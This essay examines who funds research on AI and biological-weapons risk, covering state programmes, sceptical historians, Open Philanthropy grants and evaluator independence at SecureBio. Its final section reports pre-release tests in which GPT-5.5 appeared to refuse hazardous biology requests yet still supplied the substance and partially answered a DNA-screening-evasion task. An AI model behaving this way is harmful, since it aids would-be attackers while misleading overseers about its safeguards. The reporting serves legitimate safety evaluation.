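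Even if states pose the greater danger, AI may not increase that danger more than it increases the danger from amateurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a state releasing a pandemic pathogen is 1 in 1,000 a year and AI raises it by a tenth, adding 1 in 10,000. If the chance for amateurs is only 1 in 100,000 but AI makes it ten times as high, that adds 9 in 100,000, almost as much. Someone could therefore agree with Lentzos about biological weapons in general and still reasonably study chatbots and amateurs.

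### What the US government says about current programmes

In its report on arms control compliance, the State Department (2025) assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia was continuing a multi-million-dollar renovation of a military institute that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. The department judged that Iran had not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. It was less definite about China, but cited military research on toxins and a lack of evidence that China had dismantled a programme that ran until at least the late 1980s.

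The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in its annual threat assessment in March that most states with chemical or biological programmes had developed the weapons for tactical purposes such as targeted killings and special operations. Some had also maintained or expanded large-scale battlefield capabilities. China, North Korea and Russia probably know how to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins, and North Korea is still pursuing pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases. The assessment often discusses chemical and biological weapons together, so it is hard to tell how much of the concern is about biological weapons. Its pages on terrorism don't mention them.

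Neither document has much on AI. The State Department thought China could probably use publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons, but that would be true of almost any country with good universities. The intelligence agencies wrote that AI could help design weapons in general. Where they discussed new biological threats, they named synthetic biology, gene editing and other techniques, but not AI.

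These assessments could also be wrong. Cross and Carus note that the Allies overestimated Germany's programme in the Second World War, apparently had no idea how large Japan's was, and later badly underestimated the Soviet one. They think intelligence agencies still mostly can't detect a small covert programme, because the research looks like ordinary civilian science. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, held a workshop on the subject in 2026. According to the summary by its research centre, CGSR (2026), experts had become more aware of how uncertain their knowledge of state programmes was, and had a "clearer sense of risk and danger than of extant threat".

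### The grants

The clearest evidence against the charge of neglect is Open Philanthropy's support for the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to it, totalling about $12.4 million.

| When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | $410,000 | Fellows, research and workshops on preventing biological weapons |
| November 2020 | $2,050,000 | Policy research and mentoring on preventing biological weapons and responding to weapons programmes |
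| 2022 | $2,898,350 | Biosecurity fellowships and policy work |
| Two later grants, one for 2024 | $467,722 | Biosecurity fellowships |
| Most recent | $6,530,000 | Biosecurity fellowships, policy and general operations |

The November 2020 grant came closest to what Lentzos had asked for. Open Philanthropy described part of its purpose as "responding to the threat of bioweapons programs", and the grant's investigator was Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later wrote the plan for masks and clean air. The grant grew to well over twice its original $780,000, which is still the figure given in Good Ventures' *Council on Strategic Risks — Biological Weapons Prevention (November 2020)* (2020).

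After 2020 the stated purposes became broader. Open Philanthropy gave the $2.9 million for a fellowship programme and "work on biosecurity policy", a phrase that could cover Russian laboratories or American hospital stockpiles. The largest grant runs for three years and can also pay for the Council's running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Council on Strategic Risks — Biosecurity Fellowships, Policy, and General Operations*. None of the six titles mentions a treaty, deterrence or a particular country.

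Open Philanthropy gave much less for work on the Biological Weapons Convention itself. It lists $43,484 for a 2024 retreat on the treaty at Wilton Park, a British government conference centre. The Council's latest grant averages roughly $2.2 million a year, about fifty times as much. Some grantees with broader programmes, such as NTI, may well have spent Open Philanthropy's money on treaty work too.

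### Comparing the two kinds of work

By one count, work on state weapons programmes received more funding than work on amateurs. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio, which did much of the work on chatbots and amateurs, grants of $1.4 million and $4 million, together less than half of what the Council received. Other funders provided the $1.9 million for the Cambridge trial.

These totals depend on how the grants are classified. If only grants whose titles mention biological weapons count as work on states, the Council's total falls to $2.46 million. Open Philanthropy's $14 million gift to RAND could count as funding for work on novice uplift, because RAND ran one of the first trials of AI-assisted attack planning. That would raise the total for novices to more than $19 million. But RAND also studies states, so the gift could be counted there instead. The $5.1 million in general support for the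 Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on several extreme risks, could be divided between the two categories in almost any proportion.

Better labels would only partly solve this. An organisation that gets a grant for fellowships can then spend its own fellowship money on something else, and a fellow may spend a year on North Korea or on DNA screening. Spending on masks is also hard to classify, because masks would work against a pathogen whether or not it came from a state programme. Showing what donors paid for would require figures on grantees' staff time by project, which grantees rarely publish.

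I would use these totals only as evidence that Open Philanthropy spent substantial sums on people who study state weapons.

### Research on what AI would add

Little work addresses AI and state weapons programmes specifically, and most of it is discussion rather than measurement. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) lists questions for future research, drawn from five workshops with experts on AI safety and deterrence. This RAND paper covers states as well as other attackers, and its announcement lists no sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable on AI and biology in June 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, and published the results as *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

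Livermore's workshop had government backing. Its reading list, also from CGSR (2026), summarises an article arguing that AI can lower some barriers but that real-world testing and delivery are still the biggest practical obstacles. The article recommends concentrating intelligence and defences on a few capable, motivated states. If the article is right about the obstacles, a chatbot would help a state least with testing and delivery, where it would have the most difficulty.

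Several other publications instead discuss how AI could help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. President Trump proposed this to the United Nations General Assembly, and Annett, Giordano and Melley welcomed the idea as a significant milestone (*How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026). *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, is more cautious. It describes proposals to detect weapons programmes with AI as largely untested and sometimes politically contentious, and concentrates on more routine tasks, such as checking laboratory records and classifying exports.

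The nearest thing to a measurement comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both tested whether AI helps biologists with PhDs to plan an attack on paper. Unlike a biologist alone with a search engine, scientists in a state programme have colleagues, unpublished results and perhaps decades of records, so they would probably gain less from an AI model's general knowledge than the companies' volunteers did. They might gain more from a model that designs new agents, because they could build and test its designs. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these effects.

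### Why the gap exists

Secrecy partly explains the limited research on state weapons programmes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international expert review, notes that key evidence about attackers and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, and that the danger of the weapons often rules out testing. An outside researcher can't visit a Russian military laboratory to see where its scientists get stuck. But secrecy and danger didn't prevent the Cambridge trial, which used harmless materials, and a similar trial could give teams of professional virologists a difficult but harmless project. Paying forty scientists $100,000 a year for six months would cost $2 million, about as much as the whole Cambridge trial, and laboratory costs would be extra.

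Donors may also have assumed that intelligence agencies were already covering the subject well enough. Agencies have satellites, informants and far more money than think tanks, so a grant for a think tank to count North Korean laboratories might add little. The agencies' past mistakes weaken this argument somewhat, since a second opinion is most useful where the first has often been wrong, but an outsider with less information may be wrong more often.

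A better reason is that grants have little influence over governments. When a test shows that an AI model is dangerous, the company can add safeguards before release, but Russia is harder to influence. According to the State Department, the United States and Russia held no discussions in 2024 about Russia's violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* explains that the treaty has no verification mechanism, and that a country that suspects a breach can do little except ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A donor could therefore think states were the main threat and still decide that the money would achieve more elsewhere.

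This doesn't fully excuse the tiny sum for the treaty retreat. Diplomacy is slow, but meetings and research papers are cheap, and other funders have paid for some. The Geneva Science-Policy Interface, for example, supported the International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). A donor could also pay someone to test whether AI can spot a hidden programme in open records, which SIPRI's researchers say has hardly been tried.

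The older security donors had left before Open Philanthropy arrived, so it didn't push them out. With them gone, no other large foundation was likely to fund a subject that Open Philanthropy gave low priority.

The donors' beliefs probably mattered too. Open Philanthropy focused on events that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Poisoning a dissident or using a toxin on the battlefield would kill far fewer. If the intelligence agencies are right that most state programmes are meant for such uses, most fall outside Open Philanthropy's focus. Programmes working on contagious pathogens could cause an event on that scale, through war or by accident, and the Council's grants suggest that Open Philanthropy recognised this.

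### What a study of states might have changed

The idea that state programmes should be the first concern long predates the donors' funding, and Open Philanthropy knew about it. Governments have since paid for most of the work on these programmes, and much of it is classified, so there is no public body of results to compare with the donors' work.

Nobody studied whether AI mainly helps states, and Open Philanthropy had at least one reason to avoid the answer. A capable state can make its own DNA and run its own AI models, so a finding that AI mainly helps states would have made two of the funder's favoured defences, synthesis screening and safeguards on companies' chatbots, look less valuable. It would not have weakened the case for masks. There is no sign that anyone at Open Philanthropy reasoned this way or turned down such a study, but its rejected applications aren't public.

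Public discussion has only partly shifted from novices to skilled attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still says that developers added extra safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper thresholds concern experts. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call asks for tests with experts. For a trial to be useful, researchers would have to specify in advance what result would count as no uplift, and they would need to test teams, since no state would assign weapons development to one person.

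## Sceptical research and who paid for it

Since long before chatbots, scholars of past weapons programmes have argued that most failed because of problems with people and organisation, and only rarely for lack of written information. A trial with teams of scientists would test that idea. Kathleen Vogel, one of the best known of these scholars, had almost no grants for research on biological weapons between 2012 and 2022. That gap is weak evidence that donors paid only for alarming research, because it opened before Open Philanthropy made its large biosecurity grants, and money from Open Philanthropy's main funders helped to end it.

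### Why well-funded programmes failed

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University found that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely gives a government what it expected, however much it spends. In her account, the main obstacle is acquiring tacit knowledge. A programme therefore needs a team whose members stay long enough to learn from one another, and managers who let them talk. Secrecy makes this harder because it separates people who would otherwise teach each other.

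Vogel, now at Arizona State University, made a related complaint about threat analysts. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* covers Soviet work on anthrax, two experiments in synthetic genomics, and the mobile weapons laboratories that American intelligence wrongly believed Iraq had before the 2003 invasion. According to Angeli Patel's write-up of a talk Vogel gave in 2013, Vogel thought analysts concentrated on written knowledge and on what a technology could produce, and forgot the skill needed to use it. An analyst who makes this mistake will treat every published method or new machine as a new capability.

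Four scholars who reviewed *Barriers to Bioweapons* for ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3* agreed that the book significantly broadened research on how weapons spread.

But historians can study only the programmes that somebody discovered or a government admitted to, and a small successful one might have stayed hidden. The programmes in these books also ended before language models were available. They show that tacit knowledge was scarce, but don't rule out that AI could supply some of it. Sandbrink drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history in June 2023, writing that GPT-4 could already provide information that might have let past weapons efforts succeed.

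### Applying the doubts to AI

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended her argument to AI in a podcast interview that George Mason University (2024) summarised. She said that new tools don't remove the barrier, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. In 2014, Filippa Lentzos and two colleagues questioned the "myths" around synthetic biology. Ten years later, she and other colleagues criticised both complacency and exaggeration about AI in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, "Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons" (2024).

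Scepticism also came from the NSCEB, a commission that the US Congress had set up to study biotechnology. Its *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) concluded that language models did not at that time significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. The paper advised policymakers to consider what type of tool someone was using, how skilled they were in the laboratory and what they intended to do.

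Aidan Peppin and twelve co-authors made the most systematic sceptical case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, first posted in December 2024. They examined two threat models, one in which language models help people find information and plan an attack, and another in which specialised biological tools help them design something harmful.

Peppin and colleagues found four studies of language models: the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies with null results, and a test by Anthropic. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but published too little detail for anyone to judge it. Peppin and colleagues added that information matters mainly near the start of the long chain of steps from an attacker's first intention to a release. They knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at the later stages.

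They thought biological tools were also less dangerous than people feared. The tools failed in unexpected ways, needed skilled users, and depended on data that were expensive to produce and often privately owned. The risk was therefore mostly limited to states and other sophisticated groups, which is close to what Sandbrink had expected.

This was a fair summary of the evidence in 2024, but some of the conclusions went further than the evidence. Peppin and colleagues concluded from "no statistically significant uplift" that language models did not "meaningfully increase the risk", although the RAND and OpenAI trials were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. They also argued that an attack might remain unlikely even if AI improved access to information. That is true, but AI could double the risk of an attack and the attack would still be unlikely. They did say that their findings didn't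 cover future models and that dismissing the risk altogether would be irresponsible.

Li and colleagues had already answered the objection that knowledge isn't the real obstacle, in an appendix to their paper on the WMDP test. They gave three reasons for testing knowledge anyway. Automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials easier to get. Some knowledge helps people get around the other obstacles. And an attacker who learns about a more dangerous agent could do more harm, even if the chance of success stays the same. The second reason is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on a forecast and gives grounds to doubt that information and materials are separate problems.

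### How the sceptics' claims have aged

Later evidence counts most against the claim that chatbots add little to what people can already find on the internet. Novices did much better with AI in the computer trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, and so did biologists in Anthropic's 2026 planning test. The October update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which models troubleshot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested, using knowledge that virologists consider rare. The update concludes that some of the specialised knowledge and laboratory skill that once held back weapons development may spread more widely.

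The sceptics' low opinion of biological tools also looks dated. According to the same update, AI systems can now design proteins that bind to human targets far better than natural ones do. The sceptics are still right that someone has to make and test these proteins in a laboratory.

The evidence better supports the sceptics' central claim, that information alone doesn't get a beginner through the laboratory work. The Cambridge trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure. But some of its results fit poorly with a theory based on tacit knowledge, since many beginners learned to grow human cells without a teacher, and wrong advice from the models probably caused many of the failures in the DNA task. A more accurate model could prevent such failures even if beginners' manual skills didn't improve.

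Some evidence also supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about new tools. At Los Alamos, an AI model kept directing volunteers to a red button that didn't exist, and they had to work out that it was wrong. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher interviewed by Wiblin, gives the usual reply that AI agents can complete more and more steps without human help, so more people can attempt dangerous work. This answers her point only if the agents also catch their own mistakes, because a novice can't catch them.

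Nobody has tested the most distinctive part of the historical argument, which concerns teams. Participants in the Cambridge trial worked alone for eight weeks, but the problems Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described, such as experienced people leaving and departments keeping secrets from each other, take years to appear. AI might ease these problems by keeping a record of what departed colleagues knew, or it might make no difference because the problems come from how governments run secret projects.

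### Who paid the historians

Vogel's main early funder was the Carnegie Corporation, one of the security donors that had left the field by the time Open Philanthropy looked into it. Carnegie Corporation's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2015) says the foundation's decade-long programme on biological weapons supported her research. According to Carnegie Corporation's *Reducing Biological Risks to Security* (2015), that programme entered its closing phase in early 2009.

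Vogel lists her grants in her curriculum vitae. These are the largest private ones for research on biological weapons.

| Period | Funder | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | Carnegie Corporation | The former Soviet weapons complex | $78,400 |
| 2005–2006 | Ploughshares Fund | Bioterrorism and new biotechnology | $23,656 |
| 2008–2011 | Carnegie Corporation | Oral history of American and Soviet weapons scientists | $290,000 |
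| 2022–2024 | Good Ventures | Chemical and biological weapons in assassinations | $354,749 |
| 2023–2025 | Good Ventures | Apocalyptic groups and chemical and biological weapons | $354,750 |

Her Carnegie funding ended in December 2011, and the first Good Ventures grant came in September 2022. None of the research grants she lists between those dates has biological weapons in its title. She received a few thousand dollars for a documentary about anthrax programmes, and the rest of her funding was for subjects such as intelligence analysis and gene editing in China. She continued to publish on biological weapons, and some of the grants on other subjects may have helped with that.

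Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, then gave Vogel $709,499, nearly twice as much as Carnegie and Ploughshares had given together, before adjusting for inflation. Some of it probably came out of the $1.39 million that Open Philanthropy gave for estimating how likely biological threats are. Vogel did not share the donor's alarm. In 2015 she had published an article called "Does Chicken Little Always Have to Shape Bioterrorism Policy?" Glenn Cross, one of her partners on both projects, and Seth Carus later argued that advances in biology were unlikely to start an arms race.

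The choice of subjects is less one-sided than one might expect. Apocalyptic groups fit Open Philanthropy's interest in people who might want to kill on an enormous scale. Assassinations don't, because they are among the uses of these weapons least likely to cause the collapse of civilisation. Neither grant was about AI. The AI grants on Vogel's list concern intelligence work, security and cybersecurity, and none of them paid her to study whether a chatbot can replace the tacit knowledge she is known for writing about.

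Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's funding is harder to trace. Before joining George Mason, she spent a decade at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, which received Carnegie Corporation grants for work on biological weapons threat reduction in 2004 and on the security implications of synthetic biology in 2005. Nothing links those grants to her book. She and Vogel later studied gene editing in China with money from the US Air Force and the National Science Foundation. Lentzos works at King's College London, and the commission had public money. Sceptics therefore had several possible sources of income besides Open Philanthropy, but few of those sources paid for research on AI and weapons.

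### Cohere and Mistral

Four of the thirteen people who wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* worked for companies that sell AI models. Peppin, Nick Frosst and Sara Hooker were at Cohere or its research lab, and Marie Pellat was at Mistral. The others were at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder.

Cohere and Mistral both stood to gain from the recommendations of Peppin and colleagues. The paper recommended focusing on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models, which are the main products of both companies. It also advised against requiring assessments that lack validity or rigour. A compulsory biology test costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so it would be a greater burden for Cohere and Mistral than for OpenAI or Google. Mistral also releases open-weight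 models, which some of the papers warning of biological risk proposed restricting.

None of this makes the paper wrong. Most of its authors had no such employer, and it relied almost entirely on published work that anyone can check. The group also invited criticism and thanked Moulange and Markus Anderljung, two co-authors of the policy paper on open models that 1a3orn attacked, for their comments. But to be consistent, readers who discount the MIT classroom exercise because of its authors' ties to Open Philanthropy would have to discount this paper to a similar degree.

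Peppin and colleagues also noticed that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of their four studies. They treated this as a weakness in the evidence, since one firm's methods could have affected all three. Open Philanthropy had supported both Gryphon and RAND, so much of the evidence sceptics relied on came from its grantees.

### Sceptics with Open Philanthropy's money

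In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn accused Open Philanthropy of paying for research that would give the same result whatever the state of the world. James Smith replied in a comment that Open Philanthropy had funded a counterexample, a paper by an author named Montague arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access would do little to reduce it.

Montague argues that neither biotechnology nor AI helps much with two problems in the later stages of an attack. An attacker who wants a large effect has to know how an agent behaves in the real environment, which can be learned only from data collected there. The attacker then has to release it, which is largely a matter of logistics.

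If that is right, it undermines much of the case for worrying about chatbots, even without an appeal to tacit knowledge. The argument applies best to attacks meant to have very large consequences, because their planners need to know what will happen. Someone content with a small or unpredictable result could skip some of these steps. AI could also raise the risk somewhat by helping with earlier stages, even if the hardest ones stayed as hard. Still, a funder that only wanted support for restrictions on AI would probably not have chosen this paper.

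Another example is a paper that 1a3orn had praised from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. It argued that developing a weapon is the main obstacle and knowing how is a smaller one. David Manheim, whom Open Philanthropy once paid to evaluate the existential risk from infectious disease, raised a different doubt, telling Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer was that most people don't want to commit it. The usual reply is that the few who do are rarely skilled biologists, and that AI could give them the skills they lack.

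These papers had much less influence than the alarmed ones. 1a3orn had traced many of the alarmed papers' citations back to the MIT classroom exercise. Peppin and colleagues, who had good reason to look for sceptical work, gave the exercise a paragraph and a row in their table of studies but did not discuss Montague's paper. Smith pointed out that 1a3orn hadn't cited Montague's paper either. Peppin and colleagues did use work from the Future of Humanity Institute, taking their description of the stages of an attack from a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, who both worked there.

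Montague's paper may have gone unnoticed for ordinary reasons. It was in an online archive for the philosophy of science, where few people working on AI policy would look. Its argument was also harder to summarise than the classroom exercise's story about students and chatbots, which anyone could repeat in a sentence.

### Three meanings of "unfunded"

People who complain that sceptical research went unfunded may mean that nobody proposed it, that a donor refused to fund it, or that researchers did it and the field ignored them. The last complaint is about attention rather than money, but people often conflate the three because in each case the literature seems to contain few sceptics.

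Neglect after publication is easy to see in public records, because anyone can read a reference list. Montague's paper is a reasonable example of neglect, but the literature on tacit knowledge was read and used. Sandbrink drew on Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and Vogel advised the Cambridge trial. Luca Righetti, one of that trial's senior authors, co-founded the podcast *Hear This Idea*, whose episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* covers whether AI will overcome the need for expertise. NTI, an Open Philanthropy grantee, also included her in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues), a collection of essays on discouraging state programmes. The same collection contains London's *"Emergent Abilities," AI, and Biosecurity*, which criticises the ambiguity of claims that AI models suddenly acquire new abilities. People who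 worried about AI evidently read the sceptics, but many of them came to see tacit knowledge as an obstacle that AI might remove.

Peppin and colleagues observed that papers from AI safety researchers and papers from specialists in managing biological risks rarely cite each other. As a result, papers that raise alarm could receive too little criticism, and sceptical biologists may be judging AI models they know little about.

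Rejected applications are much harder to trace. Open Philanthropy's aren't public, and applicants who hope for money next year have a reason not to mention a rejection. Government decisions are sometimes better documented. In April 2025, the Trump administration terminated a $74,928 grant on Vogel's list, which the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded for research on AI and intelligence analysis. This is the clearest case of a funder dropping one of these sceptics, but the funder was a government and the project wasn't about biological weapons.

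Research that nobody proposed leaves no record, but a scholar's career can hint at it. Vogel's funded projects moved away from biological weapons when Carnegie's money ended and returned to them when Good Ventures offered funding. This is consistent with scholars proposing what somebody will pay for. But she may have applied for other weapons grants without success, or may have wanted a change. She spent several of the years in between working on human trafficking for the State Department.

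Legal risk, as well as donors' choices, might keep a study from being proposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who test AI's help with weapons could inadvertently break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they often test harmless substitutes instead. Sceptics face the same restrictions, which would make it particularly hard for them to show that people still can't make a real weapon with AI's help.

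Public records support a limited version of the complaint. The field largely overlooked at least one sceptical paper that Open Philanthropy had reportedly funded. No public evidence shows that the funder refused sceptical proposals, and its grants to Vogel make a blanket refusal implausible. It remains unknown whether some sceptics did not apply because they expected a refusal.

### The same test for the sceptics

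The sceptics' ideas came well before Open Philanthropy's money, but another donor may have helped them develop. Carnegie was already supporting Vogel's research in 2000, six years before she published an article on how biological weapons spread. Carnegie, other foundations, universities and government agencies all paid for some of the sceptical work, a wider range of funders than supported the papers that raised alarm. Agreement among researchers with such different funders is some evidence that the findings about past programmes are sound.

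The sceptical studies differed in how far they could contradict their funders. Carnegie wanted to stop biological weapons from spreading, so evidence that they are hard to make was not the finding most useful to it. Montague's conclusions directly contradicted Open Philanthropy's concern about AI. The company employees who worked on *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* took less of a risk, because a sceptical conclusion suited their employers. Their review of published studies could in principle have reached either conclusion, but they chose what to include. It covered two threat models in detail and dealt much more briefly with help in the laboratory, including OpenAI's finding that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

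The sceptics were also slow to revise their claims. The version of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* published for a conference in June 2025 notes that President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order, but its table of studies still ends with Claude 3, a model from March 2024, and its abstract still concludes that current models pose no immediate risk. By then, o3 had scored roughly twice the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic had added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. The conference's deadlines probably explain some of the delay.

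## Whether grantees changed their claims to suit funders

Sceptics and alarmed researchers have both been slow to revise their claims, though not necessarily because of money. The charge against grantees is that they wrote something different, or wrote less, because of who was funding them. Proving this would require knowing what they would have written with other funding, which nobody can observe. Four kinds of evidence come close to proof, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

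| Possible sign of adjustment | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Wording shifts after a grant | The evidence changed | Whether researchers without the grant shifted too |
| Results stay unpublished | They are dangerous or commercially confidential | Who decided, and whether the study was registered in advance |
| A topic disappears | Staff came to think it mattered less, or left | Old proposals and records of staff time |
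| Someone reports pressure, or denies it | A grudge, or gratitude | Names, documents and a second witness |

This evidence is harder to interpret if the funder chose people who already agreed with it. Kevin Esvelt was worried about amateurs and engineered viruses before ChatGPT existed, and two of his co-authors on the MIT classroom paper worked at SecureBio. SecureBio's warnings about chatbots probably reflect views its staff would hold whoever funded them. Even a change of wording may be unrelated to donors. For example, Gopal and colleagues revised their hackathon paper in 2023 after critics attacked it.

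The most informative case would be a grantee that takes money from a funder it has reason to criticise. SecureBio has been in that position since 2026, because one half of the organisation tests OpenAI's models and the other half has a large grant from the OpenAI Foundation.

### From Open Philanthropy to the OpenAI Foundation

SecureBio relied heavily on Open Philanthropy for its first few years. It received $1.4 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2024, and Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records a further grant of $3.43 million in February 2025 for early warning of new pathogens. An earlier $570,000 for the same purpose and two small grants for AI testing bring the total to about $9.5 million.

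The OpenAI Foundation's grant is $17.2 million for about a year's work, nearly twice the total of those six grants. It funds SecureBio's detection division, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio says the aim is to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every three days, a warning eleven days earlier would come when about a thirteenth as many people have been infected.

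Jeff Kaufman, who leads the division, has publicly described how the grant came about. In May 2025 he met Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. When Kaufman shared his notes of a later call with his team, their main response was that OpenAI might start by not making models that could help cause a pandemic. Shavit and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, later moved from the company to the OpenAI Foundation, where the discussions continued. Zaremba now runs the foundation's AI Resilience programme, which also plans to support independent testing of AI models.

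The foundation and OpenAI are separate bodies with almost identical boards. The foundation's endowment is a stake of about a quarter in the company, so a report that hurt OpenAI's business would also hurt the foundation's finances.

SecureBio's AI division has become a larger part of the organisation, tripling its headcount in 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*). Companies typically pay for their own models to be tested, and OpenAI covered the costs of SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5. Kaufman considers this a closer tie than the foundation's grant, since the fee goes to the evaluators themselves. The fee is more direct, but the grant is probably far larger than any fee, and evaluators can feel loyal to colleagues whose jobs depend on the grant.

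### Rules against conflicts of interest

SecureBio has tried to keep its AI and detection divisions apart. They have separate leaders and budgets, and the foundation's money is kept in a separate account. The terms of the grant allow only the detection division to spend that money, and they don't limit what anyone at SecureBio may publish. Kaufman doesn't review the AI division's reports before they come out, and he says nobody else in his division does either.

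In its published rules for testing models, SecureBio promises to disclose in every public report whether it was paid, and never to accept funding that depends on the results. AI companies see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information. They have no authority to remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio promises to tell readers if any redaction affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report when that seems necessary, so that readers needn't rely on the company's summary. OpenAI gave SecureBio's test its own section in the document released with GPT-5.5.

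Other evaluators have accepted weaker terms or set themselves stricter ones. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published about it. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers can take it into account, but they can't know what METR would have published without that requirement. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, set a stricter rule on funding in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It charges companies a market rate but refuses any other grant or investment from an organisation whose models it tests or expects to test.

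Read literally, Apollo's rule might still allow a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, because Apollo would be testing the company's models and not the foundation's. But the rule's purpose suggests that Apollo should refuse one. Unlike a fee for a defined piece of work, a grant is a favour that the donor may not repeat. SecureBio's grant lasts only a year, so renewal comes up almost at once. One critic told Kaufman that several years of guaranteed money would have been a better sign of independence. Kaufman replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and conceded that this might have been a mistake.

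Kaufman worries most about access to the models. Under its rules, SecureBio must ask for versions without safety filters and tell readers if it thinks its access was too limited, but companies can refuse its requests. They decide who may test a model before release, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. An evaluator that annoys a company could lose its next invitation even if it never took the company's money. He thinks the best available fix is for governments to require the tests.

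### The GPT-5.5 evaluation

Kaufman's main evidence that SecureBio stayed independent is its April 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.5. The foundation had been sending encouraging signals for months but hadn't decided, and the AI division's leaders knew this when they published a critical report. By his account, the model often appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then gave the substance of the answer under another description, and he called the safeguards "illusory" on those tests.

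He helped to secure the grant and runs the division that received it, so he has an interest in seeing the conflict as manageable. By his own account, he also isn't close to the AI division's work, so he is a poor source on how its staff choose their words. But the evaluation is public, and it mostly supports his factual claims.

SecureBio had access to the model for about a week, with OpenAI's separate biological content filter switched off. In one set of protein-design tasks with possible harmful uses, the model refused in every run of the planning task, but its answers still scored points. In another task, it produced a refusal and then continued working, sometimes until the task was finished. It refused wholly or partly in 23% of attempts at a test of evading DNA synthesis screening, but usually still submitted a partially correct answer. SecureBio's biologists saw the same pattern in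 about 22 hours of open-ended conversation.

The report's tone is much milder than Kaufman's. Its summary describes "relatively robust refusals and redirections" and says the model regularly steered people towards less hazardous answers. The summary also warns that differently worded prompts could weaken the refusals, and that the model might help experts plan. It doesn't mention that a refusal could contain the solution, which Kaufman considers the most serious finding.

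That could be a small case of the generosity he fears, or it could be ordinary scientific caution. The evaluators hadn't tested the model with its content filter on or systematically tried to break its safeguards, so "illusory" would have been too strong a word for the product as OpenAI sold it. The report's restrained wording therefore isn't good evidence that they adjusted their claims to suit a funder, though it does make the episode less defiant than Kaufman suggests.

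SecureBio also has an interest in alarming results. When it announced the OpenAI Foundation grant, it said early warning matters now because AI models score higher than every expert it has tested, so the AI division's findings help the detection division raise money. A report that GPT-5.5 beats all the virologists does not hurt SecureBio with donors who worry about pandemics, and OpenAI may even be pleased to have such a capable model. Only the findings about faulty safeguards really set SecureBio against the company.

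### Could anyone detect a gradual drift?

Kaufman worries that reports could slowly become kinder without anyone asking. He has the same worry about donations from Anthropic's employees, because SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too. He asked readers to speak up if they see unfair praise, or unfair criticism from people trying too hard to look independent. He doesn't expect anyone to demand a favourable report, but has promised to object publicly if that happens, and to resign if necessary.

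The next report on an OpenAI model presents unflattering results in fairly kind language. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol test, SecureBio compared the model's 66% refusal rate for high-risk prompts with the rate of over 90% that the best models achieve. It also reported that a version without safeguards had set a new record for evading DNA synthesis screening. Yet it thanked OpenAI for the opportunity and said it expected its analysis to "help OpenAI continue to deploy AI models that lessen the risk" of misuse.

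SecureBio tested both models before it announced the grant, so neither report shows how it writes about a donor's sister company after receiving the money. A fair comparison would also need later reports, and reports on other companies' models as a control. Readers could score the reports for severity with the company names removed.

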